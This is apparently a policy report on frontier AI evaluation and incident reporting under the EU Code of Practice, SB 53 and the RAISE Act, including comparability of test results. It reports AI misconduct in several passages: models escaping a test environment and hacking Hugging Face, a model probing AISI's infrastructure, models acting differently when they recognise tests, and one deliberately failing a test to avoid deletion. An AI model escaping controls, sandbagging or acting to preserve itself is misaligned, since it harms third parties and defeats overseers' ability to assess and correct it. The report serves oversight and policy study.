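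Security is also a reasonable concern. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case, and it increased its security spending. An evaluator with access to unreleased models or a developer's internal records would be a more attractive target. This supports having evaluators work on-site on company equipment, but it doesn't explain why they should see less once they are there.

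Critics of OpenAI's pilot have focused on how much access evaluators get. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised, and Transluce wrote that its access isn't comparable. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings.

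Apollo Research also can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from a careless remark by one engineer, but it could also keep an accurate warning out of the report. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

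In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) considers talk of "auditing" premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. This objection would apply even to an evaluator with full access. An evaluator of these risks has to rely much more on judgement than a financial auditor, who can check accounts against established rules. Other researchers can't improve on that judgement, or build standards from it, unless they see the evidence.

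Her argument is strongest for results such as METR's November findings, where much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. It is weaker for working jailbreaks or instructions for making a weapon, which a company has good reason to keep private. The AI Office is in a better position than the public because the AI Act lets it request documents from a provider. It could ask Anthropic for the evidence behind METR's conclusions, including the parts withheld from METR's readers.

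## Reporting results and incidents

After testing a model, a developer must decide how much of the results to share with the regulator, the public and other companies. The AI Office can expect nearly all the detail, but publishing the same detail could show an attacker where the model is most useful. The Forum has written guidance on publishing biological test results and runs a confidential channel between its members. It is not involved in the reports that companies must make to governments.

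### The Forum's tiers for biological results

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the information from a biological safety evaluation by how widely a company should share it. Under this precautionary approach, a company shares an item more widely only when it is confident that doing so won't reveal dangerous knowledge or draw attention to a danger.

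| Tier | Who may see it | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, field of biology, outline of the method, participants' background, models tested\*, harmless sample tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, limitations, and full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Complete threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results\*, elicitation techniques\* |
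| 3 | Those who must guard against the risk, such as the developer and, when appropriate, government agencies | Specific ways to exploit the model\*, training data, private test sets |

An asterisk means that the right tier can depend on the result. If a company says its model lacks a dangerous ability, some experts want it to publish more than usual, because outsiders need to check the claim and details of how the model failed at a dangerous task are less useful to an attacker. If the model has crossed a threshold, the company may publish little more than an overall risk level. This is sensible for safety, but it gives the public the least information about models that have crossed a threshold, where the company's judgement matters most.

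Many of the experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted companies to publish their elicitation techniques, but the experts did not reach a consensus, so the Forum put the techniques in Tier 2. It suggests that a company could still publish how many hours its testers spent, or general principles such as the use of tools.

### What the AI Office receives

Under Commitment 7, a signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, and may redact only what national security law requires. The Forum's tiers therefore can't limit what the AI Office sees. Tier 3 lets companies inform government agencies "when appropriate", and a signatory has already agreed that the Model Report is such a case.

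Besides test scores, the Code's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires the company to explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin it used, and what could foreseeably make that reasoning fail. The company must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. The report covers how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months and includes any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

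For each relevant test, the company must provide all results, explain how it scored them, and include at least five random samples of what testers gave the model and what it answered. Five samples can easily miss a problem. Suppose the model refused one question in ten, which would lower its score and suggest weak elicitation. Five random samples would contain no refusal 59% of the time, while 30 samples would contain none only 4% of the time. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and probably should for a test that decides whether a release goes ahead.

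A company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. It must still submit an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for going ahead with the release and any information about material changes to the wider risk landscape. The AI Office could therefore receive those reasons up to three weeks before the supporting evidence.

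### What the public can read

The Code requires a signatory to publish a summary of its Model Report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The signatory may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken a safeguard, and it need not publish a summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before releasing a frontier model, whether or not publication would reduce risk. According to Brookings, a US think tank, the report covers the model's capabilities, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of catastrophic risk assessments. The Forum's recommendations for Tier 1 include reporting the participants' expertise and the study's limitations. A company could probably comply with SB 53 with less detail, since a summary is enough.

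STREAM, a voluntary standard that researchers published in 2025, calls for more detail about individual tests. It covers chemical and biological benchmarks and can also be used to score model reports. Developers who follow it explain how each test relates to a threat, how testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's capabilities, how the model and human experts scored, and what the developer concluded. The standard includes a template for companies and preliminary guidance on human uplift studies.

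*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed then available. It found that elicitation was the area most in need of better documentation. A company that keeps its elicitation techniques in the Forum's Tier 2 could therefore lose marks under STREAM. It can reduce this conflict between confidentiality and reporting by publishing the type of model version, the general tools and the effort involved, while keeping the exact techniques private.

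### One biological result for three kinds of reader

Suppose a company writes 200 new questions about practical problems in a biology lab. With tools and without safeguards, its model answers 124 correctly, or 62%. Specialists average 45% on the same questions. The company set its risk tier at 50% before the test, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's score runs from about 55% to 69%, so the model has clearly reached the tier. With safeguards on, it gives useful answers to only 6 questions. However, one tester finds a way to reword requests that gets past the filter.

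| Part of the result | Public | Trusted experts | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The test measures help with practical laboratory problems | Where in a threat model such help would matter | The full risk scenario |
| Score | The model beat the specialists' average and reached the company's tier | 62% against 45%, with an interpretation of the gap | All scores for all versions, with and without safeguards |
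| Elicitation | Testers used tools and spent 300 hours | The kinds of tools and fine-tuning | A full description of how testers elicited the model |
| Questions | One harmless example, with sensitive details removed | How specialists wrote and checked the questions | At least five random questions with the model's answers |
| The rewording | Nothing until the company has fixed it | That a weakness exists, without the model or the method | The weakness, as a limitation of the filter |

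The company can leave the rewording out of the public version, but it can't honestly describe the risk as low while the rewording still works. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The company should repair the filter and repeat the test before it publishes a reassuring risk level.

The transparency duty would not give California's officials a fuller account of this test, because they receive the same report as the public. If the model had scored 20%, the company would be claiming that the model lacked a dangerous ability, so the public column should then include the exact score and more about the elicitation.

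### What companies tell each other

The March 2025 agreement between members of the Frontier Model Forum covers information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The Forum gives jailbreaks and data poisoning as examples of vulnerabilities. Threats are attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it, so members can warn each other about likely attackers and their methods. Capabilities of concern include help with CBRN weapons, offensive hacking and a model's ability to act on its own.

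Members may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to improve their tests, repair their own systems or prepare for incidents. A company may not use a warning about a rival's model to make its own product sell better. The Forum set up legal and technical safeguards for the exchange to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.

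In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how companies had implemented and used the agreement. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress report the Frontier Model Forum published in February 2026, explains some of this. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which can serve both harmless and harmful purposes. The Forum did not say how many exchanges took place or describe a specific fix, so outsiders still can't judge how much the channel achieves. It plans to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers.

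Sharing collections of jailbreaks goes further than the biological tiers, which keep specific ways to exploit a model out of ordinary trusted networks. The two approaches are compatible if members share a biological jailbreak only with companies that need it to protect their own models.

Information from the channel can also create legal work for the company that receives it. Under the Code, a near miss (a serious incident that could have happened but didn't) involving a similar model can be a reason to update a Model Report or reassess a framework. The agreement's permitted uses include compliance procedures but don't mention passing information to a regulator. A member that signed the Code should decide in advance how it would explain a changed risk estimate to the AI Office without revealing confidential information.

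### When a company must report an incident

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from 12 May, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange, usually before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority after a defined event, and incident response is containing the event and recovering from it. Two days later, in slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, the Forum wrote that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

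| | Forum agreement | Code, Commitment 9 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None; members share useful information | A serious incident in which the model was directly or indirectly involved | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident |
| Deadline | None | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
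| Recipient | Other members | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another appropriate authority in an emergency | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| In force | Since March 2025 | The underlying EU duty has applied since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

The Code's deadlines run from the day the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. "Other serious harm" includes harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

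The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if they are set as though the company already knows the root cause. The Code largely avoids this problem by letting the company leave the root cause until later and record what it doesn't yet know. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response and any recommendations to the authorities. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

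The European Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that the form has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, so a company should state this at the top of the report. Under the Code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make an early report easier to approve.

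The American triggers are much narrower. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody gains access to model weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

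California law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. New York's final text, which Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, aligned some key definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But its reporting deadline is shorter, so a large developer could have to report the same qualifying incident to New York within three days and to California within 15.

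The reports are also short. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, New York requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. These details don't explain why the safeguards failed, which the Code's final report should do.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) dates the first escape attempts to about 9 July and the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July, and announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

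If the Code's rule on serious cybersecurity breaches applied, OpenAI had to send the AI Office an initial report by 23 or 24 July, assuming it recognised its models' involvement when it found the evidence. The public announcement came before that deadline but did not replace the report. The reporting period began five or six days after the attack ended, because it runs from when the company learns of its models' involvement. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time to report, although it may be breaking the Code's separate duty to keep track of relevant information.

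One argument that the rule did not apply is based on the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. As quoted by DLA Piper (2025), the definition lists death, damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights rules, and serious harm to property or the environment, but not cybersecurity breaches. The Code does list them, but it gives the Act's definitions priority if the two conflict. OpenAI could therefore argue that a break-in without one of the harms listed in the Act doesn't count. The AI Office could answer that the Code explicitly mentions cyberattacks and that the signatories accepted this reading.

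The other argument relies on the Act's exclusion of models used for research before release. OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a research model that it used only internally, so the exclusion might cover that model. The argument is less convincing for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, which was already publicly available. Under the Code, versions of a model with few or no safeguards are part of the same model, so turning off Sol's safeguards for a test would not by itself take it outside the rules.

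The AI Office couldn't yet enforce the duty in July, but the duty already applied.

Covino and colleagues conclude that the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, New York and Illinois. New York's law also wasn't yet in force. California's fourth trigger comes closest, because the models got around OpenAI's controls during a test of hacking ability, not a test designed to provoke an escape. But OpenAI would have had to report only if the models had used deception against it and the episode had shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. There was no federal duty to report either, so American officials depended on what OpenAI chose to disclose.

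OpenAI could also have used the Forum's channel. The models' hacking ability and autonomy fit the category "capabilities of concern", and a quick warning might have helped other developers check their own test environments. The flaw the models exploited fits less well, because it was in outside software and the agreement concerns vulnerabilities in frontier models. Hugging Face, the victim, would not have received a warning through this channel because it isn't a member.

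Even a full and immediate warning to every member would not have met the EU reporting duty. Article 55 requires reports to go to the AI Office, and the Forum has no authority to order a repair, investigate or pass a member's report to a regulator on its behalf. In California, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the Office of Emergency Services can instead accept reports made under a federal standard that it has designated. It has no similar power to accept a notice to an industry body.

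The Frontier Model Forum is reasonably concerned that if everything a company shares with its peers might trigger a regulatory duty, its lawyers will tell it to share less. This is a good reason to keep anomalies and minor near misses in voluntary channels. It applies much less to serious incidents, which the company must report whether or not it has told anyone else.

### A breach outside the EU and the US

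Suppose a developer's agent breaks into a public health-data portal in a country outside the EU and the US. The effects are minor, and the developer tells that country's government only three months after realising what happened.

The Code would require the developer to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of realising that its agent was involved. The Code's deadlines don't depend on where the victim is, so a cautious signatory would report. But the AI Act concerns systemic risks at Union level, so if the effects were minor and outside the Union, the developer could argue more strongly than OpenAI can about Hugging Face that no serious incident occurred. California's law probably wouldn't apply either, because a breach with minor effects and no injury falls well short of its first three triggers, and the fourth requires evidence that the agent deceived its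 developer.

Even a perfect report to European or Californian authorities might not reach the victim's government. The Code requires reports to European authorities. California can share reports with its legislature, its governor, the federal government and suitable state agencies, but the list in Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) includes no foreign governments. Data-protection laws generally require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, which it can't do if it hasn't noticed the breach. The Forum's agreement wouldn't help either, because it covers only Forum members.

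A developer whose agents can reach the open internet therefore needs its own rule for notifying victims. It could promise to notify a system's owner within, say, 72 hours of learning that its model entered the system without permission, wherever the owner is and whatever the harm. If the developer put this promise in the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could arguably enforce it.

### Models used only inside the company

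A Model Report is due when a company places a model on the market. A company could use a powerful model internally for a year without having to send the AI Office a report on it, even though the Code expects signatories to assess risks throughout a model's development. The report on a released model gives some indirect information about internal models, because it must describe how the company has used the released model to build, oversee or test others, and what it plans for the next six months. The AI Office might have learned something this way about the research model in the Hugging Face incident, but only in outline.

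California covers internal use more directly. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The statutory text on Counsel Stack exempts these summaries and the incident reports from public records requests. The public will get an annual account of the incidents that doesn't identify the companies.

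Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to be candid, but the company still writes its own summary and decides what to assess. Singer and colleagues argue that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case supports their argument, because an AI system attacked an uninvolved company and the attack probably triggered no report under the state's law.

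The Forum had published nothing specifically on reporting internal use by the end of July 2026. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* offers a possible substitute, a single report designed to satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code. Covino and colleagues, also at IAPS, want such reports to cover a model's means, motives and opportunities. For an unreleased coding agent, a company would describe what attacks the agent could carry out, any signs that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and which internal systems it can reach.

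Incident reports should also cover early signs of trouble. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face case, agents had communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July. Under the Code, the initial report includes the chain of events, so signatories must record such episodes before they know what they will lead to.

### Monitoring after release

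Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to look for evidence that its risks are no longer acceptable. The Code suggests collecting users' reports, paying people who find flaws, searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. A company that sells products built on its own model must also monitor the model inside those products.

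Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are similarly safe or safer are exempt. Signatories can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days.

The Forum's guidance is less detailed on this point. Its 2025 report on safeguards describes how developers detect misuse, and its May 2026 brief suggests combining automated monitoring with manual reviews, but neither sets a minimum. According to CADE, the AI Office discussed with signatories at the Signatory Taskforce's July meeting how information about real-world use could complement tests before release.

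A company's findings can require it to revise its Model Report. Suppose users of the watch company's assistant discover that a free parts catalogue makes its repair advice much better. The company must reassess the risk and update the report within a reasonable time, then send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. If the company plans to add the catalogue itself, and the change would undermine its case that the risk is acceptable, it must finish the assessment and the update before customers get the changed assistant. For its most capable models, the company must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable model will replace it within a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

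## Why results differ between companies

The AI Office receives Model Reports from several developers and can compare their scores, but each company chooses its own tasks, tools and scoring rules. Two equally capable models could therefore score 40% on one company's cyber tasks and 92% on another's, which would make the second model look far more dangerous.

### What a comparison needs

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposed four criteria for tests of general-purpose models. It also proposed that a group of independent researchers within the EU's institutions, separate from the Signatory Taskforce, keep the standards up to date. Appendix 3.1 of the Code already requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but not the fourth criterion, portability. A test is portable if another organisation can run it on its own systems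 without much extra engineering.

| Criterion | Meaning | How a comparison of two watch trials could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is accurate for the test setting | One company gave the easier watches to the beginners who had the model |
| External validity | The result carries over outside the test | One company used new watches with a loose screw, while people at home have old, rusty ones |
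| Reproducibility | The same data and methods give consistent results | One company didn't record its prompts and can't repeat its own score |
| Portability | Other organisations can run the test | The exam works only with one company's software |

Meeting all four criteria makes each company's result trustworthy, but two companies' scores can be compared only if they also measure the same thing.

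Scores vary even when nothing about the test changes. Paskov and colleagues cite an experiment in which the science benchmark GPQA gave noisy results over ten runs with the same wording and format. Suppose two companies each test a model on 100 tasks, and the models score 40% and 50%. If the models were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

Some free software already makes tests more portable. METR has published a common format for tasks, and AISI's Inspect toolkit lets anyone run and score a range of capability tests. In June 2026, AISI announced it was also releasing parts of the research software behind its own evaluations. Shared software removes many accidental differences, but two companies can still run the same program with different settings.

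### One model on both sides of a threshold

Results can differ because companies allow a model different numbers of attempts at each task. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, the attempts are independent, and the threshold is 60%. With one attempt per task, the model solves about 40% of the tasks, which is below the threshold. The chance that five attempts all fail is 0.6^5, or about 8%, so with five attempts the model solves about 92% of the tasks at least once and exceeds the threshold.

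| A task counts as solved if | Expected score | Compared with the 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The only attempt succeeds | 40% | Below |
| Either of two attempts succeeds | 64% | Above |
| Any of five attempts succeeds | 92% | Above |
| At least three of five attempts succeed | 32% | Below |
| All five attempts succeed | 1% | Below |

One extra attempt is enough to move this model across the threshold, so the 40% and 92% in the opening example could come from the same model.

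A regulator can't convert one kind of score into another using only the average. Another model might always solve 40% of the tasks and never solve the rest, so it would score 40% under every rule in the table. A third might have an 80% chance of solving each of half the tasks on any attempt and never solve the other half. It would also score 40% with one attempt per task, but only 50% with five. If a company reports the result of every attempt at every task, the AI Office can calculate the score under any of these rules.

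The right scoring rule depends on the threat model. If attackers can see that an attempt failed and easily try again, the score should account for repeated attempts. The single-attempt score is a closer fit for a beginner who can't try again after one mistake.

According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, OpenAI used 12 attempts at some cyber tasks, and Google DeepMind used 10 to 50. If both companies counted a task as solved when any attempt succeeded, a task that a model solves on 5% of attempts would have a 46% chance of being counted as solved with 12 attempts and a 92% chance with 50.

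The way companies count refusals can also make their results differ. Martino Lena points out that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, on the assumption that a model that refuses a task may well be able to do it. Suppose a model solves 42 of 100 tasks, fails 33 and refuses 25. Its score is 67% if refusals count as successes, 42% if they count as failures, and 56% if they are left out. OpenAI's rule is the most cautious of the three, but it makes OpenAI's model look more capable than a rival's model that behaved identically but was scored under a less cautious rule.

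### Tools, effort and cheating

Paskov and colleagues found no protocols for using and documenting prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning, all of which can change a score considerably. They criticised Meta's safety test of Llama 3, which measured how often the model complied with harmful requests but didn't account for users removing the safeguards by cheap fine-tuning. Another company that tested a model with its safeguards removed would have measured something different, even with the same requests.

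Two companies can find out how much their tools matter by swapping them. Suppose they get these results on the same tasks:

| | With company A's tools | With company B's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's model | 55% | 35% |
| Company B's model | 60% | 50% |

Company B's model scores higher than company A's with either company's tools. But if each company publishes only the result with its own tools, A's model appears stronger, at 55% against 50%, because B's tools are weaker. An attacker could replace B's tools with better ones.

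Cheating can inflate scores. During an AISI cyber test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage and leaked nothing. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. If one company reads its models' transcripts and removes false successes while another accepts the automatic grader's results, the first company's model will look less capable.

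### Secret tests and outgrown tests

Developers have a good reason to keep questions secret, because leaked questions can let a weaker model outscore a stronger one. Suppose 30 of 100 public questions have leaked into a model's training data, and the model gets all 30 right. If it can answer 40% of the other 70, it will score 58%. A model that has never seen the questions and can answer 50% of them will score 50%.

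If each company writes its own secret questions, nobody can tell whether a lower score reflects a weaker model or a harder test. A neutral organisation could keep one secret set of questions and test every model on it. Otherwise, the companies could add the same few dozen questions to their private tests. If two models do equally well on the shared questions but score 70% and 50% on the private ones, the private tests probably differ in difficulty.

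Tests also stop separating models when every new model scores close to 100%, and a few errors in the answer key may explain any remaining gap. AISI's Zero Energy range reached this point as soon as the Astra models attempted it. One model succeeded in all 12 attempts and the other in all 11, which shows with 95% confidence only that their true success rates are above about 78% and 76%. The two models still differ in time and cost, so both measures are worth recording.

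A test that has become too easy for a model can still show that the model has reached a threshold. If a company's threshold is 60% on an exam, a score of 99% leaves no doubt. But the exam can't show how far beyond the threshold the model is or which of two later models is more dangerous, so the company needs a harder exam before its next release.

### Human baselines of differing skill

The choice of human baseline can reverse a company's conclusion about a model, so two companies can disagree about the same model. Suppose a model scores 55% on a watchmaking exam. Company A compares it with watchmaking students, who average 40%, and reports that the model beats trained humans. Company B compares it with master watchmakers, who average 80%, and reports that it falls well short of experts. Both statements are true. Differences in the human participants' pay and time limits can have the same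 effect.

Companies should publish the raw scores and describe the people in their human baselines and the conditions they worked under. They could also split the cost of a single human baseline, which would help most in subjects like virology, where specialists are scarce. AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems, and an organisation testing that many can compare them all with the same group of people.

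### Models that recognise a test

Even when companies share a test and a baseline, the results are misleading if one model recognizes that it is being tested and another doesn't. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it will sabotage work or deceive its users.

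Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) described experiments in which models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. Suppose two models would both misbehave in 10% of real situations but always behave well when they recognise a test. If one recognises 20% of tests and the other 96%, testers will see misbehaviour rates of 8% and 0.4%, a 20-fold difference between two equally dangerous models.

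Real models are unlikely to be that consistent, and considering that a situation might be a test is weaker than being sure of it, so the 96% doesn't make 96% of the results worthless. Still, a low rate of misbehaviour in Mythos 5.2 is weaker evidence of safety than the same rate in a model that rarely suspects a test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that the problem becomes harder to detect as models improve, because more capable models are expected to be better at hiding what they have noticed.

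Testers can't correct for this only by reading what models write. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in AISI's testing, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A company that counted only explicit remarks about being tested would report that awareness was falling. A regulator also can't directly compare the 80% with the 96%, because correctly identifying a test is a stricter criterion than considering that it might be one.

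Awareness of being tested is a smaller problem for tests of dangerous capabilities, because recognizing a virology test doesn't help a model answer questions beyond its ability. A model can still underperform on purpose, however. IAPS describes one that worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

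In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI simultaneously published tests of each other's public models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that the companies used simulated scenarios to study misuse, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), sabotage and self-preservation. Neither company found a seriously misaligned model. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse.

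VentureBeat, however, lists o4-mini among the reasoning models that resisted jailbreaks, in contrast to general chat models such as GPT-4.1. Both accounts could be right, because a model may be good at resisting attempts to trick it and still agree too readily to direct harmful requests. "Resistance to misuse" would then be too broad a category for ranking models, even within one exercise.

The scheming tests, which looked for models covertly pursuing their own aims, also didn't produce a simple ranking. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest scheming rates, and the average across all the systems was below 25%. The companies deliberately made the scenarios extreme, so these rates don't predict how often the models would scheme in ordinary use.

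The exercise's main strength was that one team ran the same tests on two companies' models. A regulator can learn more by comparing two models' scores on Anthropic's tests than by comparing Anthropic's score on its own test with OpenAI's score on a different one. But each company knew its own models better and may have elicited more from them. Each also had a commercial interest in the result, which is a reason to give extra weight to findings that reflected badly on the tester's own model.

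The exercise concerned alignment, so it did not show whether the two companies' weapons and cyber tests would give the same result for the same model. The companies could find out by each running its own biology test on the same two models, one from each company, and checking whether both tests place the same models above the threshold.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes, which have less commercial interest in the outcome, have also had trouble getting matching results. In a November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, hallucination (made-up answers) and multilingual ability. They found that small differences in method could affect the results.

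Disagreements between AI graders and human experts, like those in the later Singapore-led exercise, can also distort comparisons between companies. If a model gives 20 harmful answers and the grader misses 40% of them, the company will report 12. A rival whose model gives 16 harmful answers will look worse if its grader catches all of them. Companies that share a set of prompts therefore also need to share a grader, or at least test their graders on the same human-marked sample.

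Cooperation has since continued through agreements between individual countries. In May 2026, AISI agreed to work with its Australian counterpart on best practices in evaluation and to share findings. In June, the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on understanding and managing AI risks. These agreements could help the institutes standardise their methods, but they contain no results to compare.

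### The proposal to set limits by perplexity

OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, which avoids many of these difficulties because it needs no exam. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued on 22 November for using it to compare developers and inform shared safety standards, and also published the company's own figures. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman built a broader proposal on the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

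OpenAI proposes that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and that a company show it has enough safeguards before it passes each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. OpenAI says the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide for a penalty.

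Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss, which carries the same information. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, when the model learns from a large amount of text, and before the reinforcement learning that teaches the model to solve problems and follow instructions.

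The measure is attractive partly because it has remained a good guide to progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Its score also improves when a company finds a more efficient way to train, which a limit on computing power would miss.

Raw perplexity isn't comparable between companies that split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each needing 500 bits to encode it. Company A's software splits the passage into 250 tokens, or 2 bits per token, which gives a perplexity of 2^2 = 4. Company B's splits it into 200 tokens, or 2.5 bits per token, which gives 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7. If the limit prohibited perplexity below 5, only A would be in breach. The companies could fix this by measuring bits per character on the same text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing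 proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a third party could build a suitable shared dataset fairly easily.

Capability gains that perplexity doesn't measure are harder to deal with. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity would therefore have captured very little of the change when reasoning models arrived.

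Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tried to measure how much progress such a limit would miss. The study covered 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with perplexity adjusted for differences in how the models split text. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall.

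If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it is, especially since a company that couldn't improve its pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable, companies can game it easily, and such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

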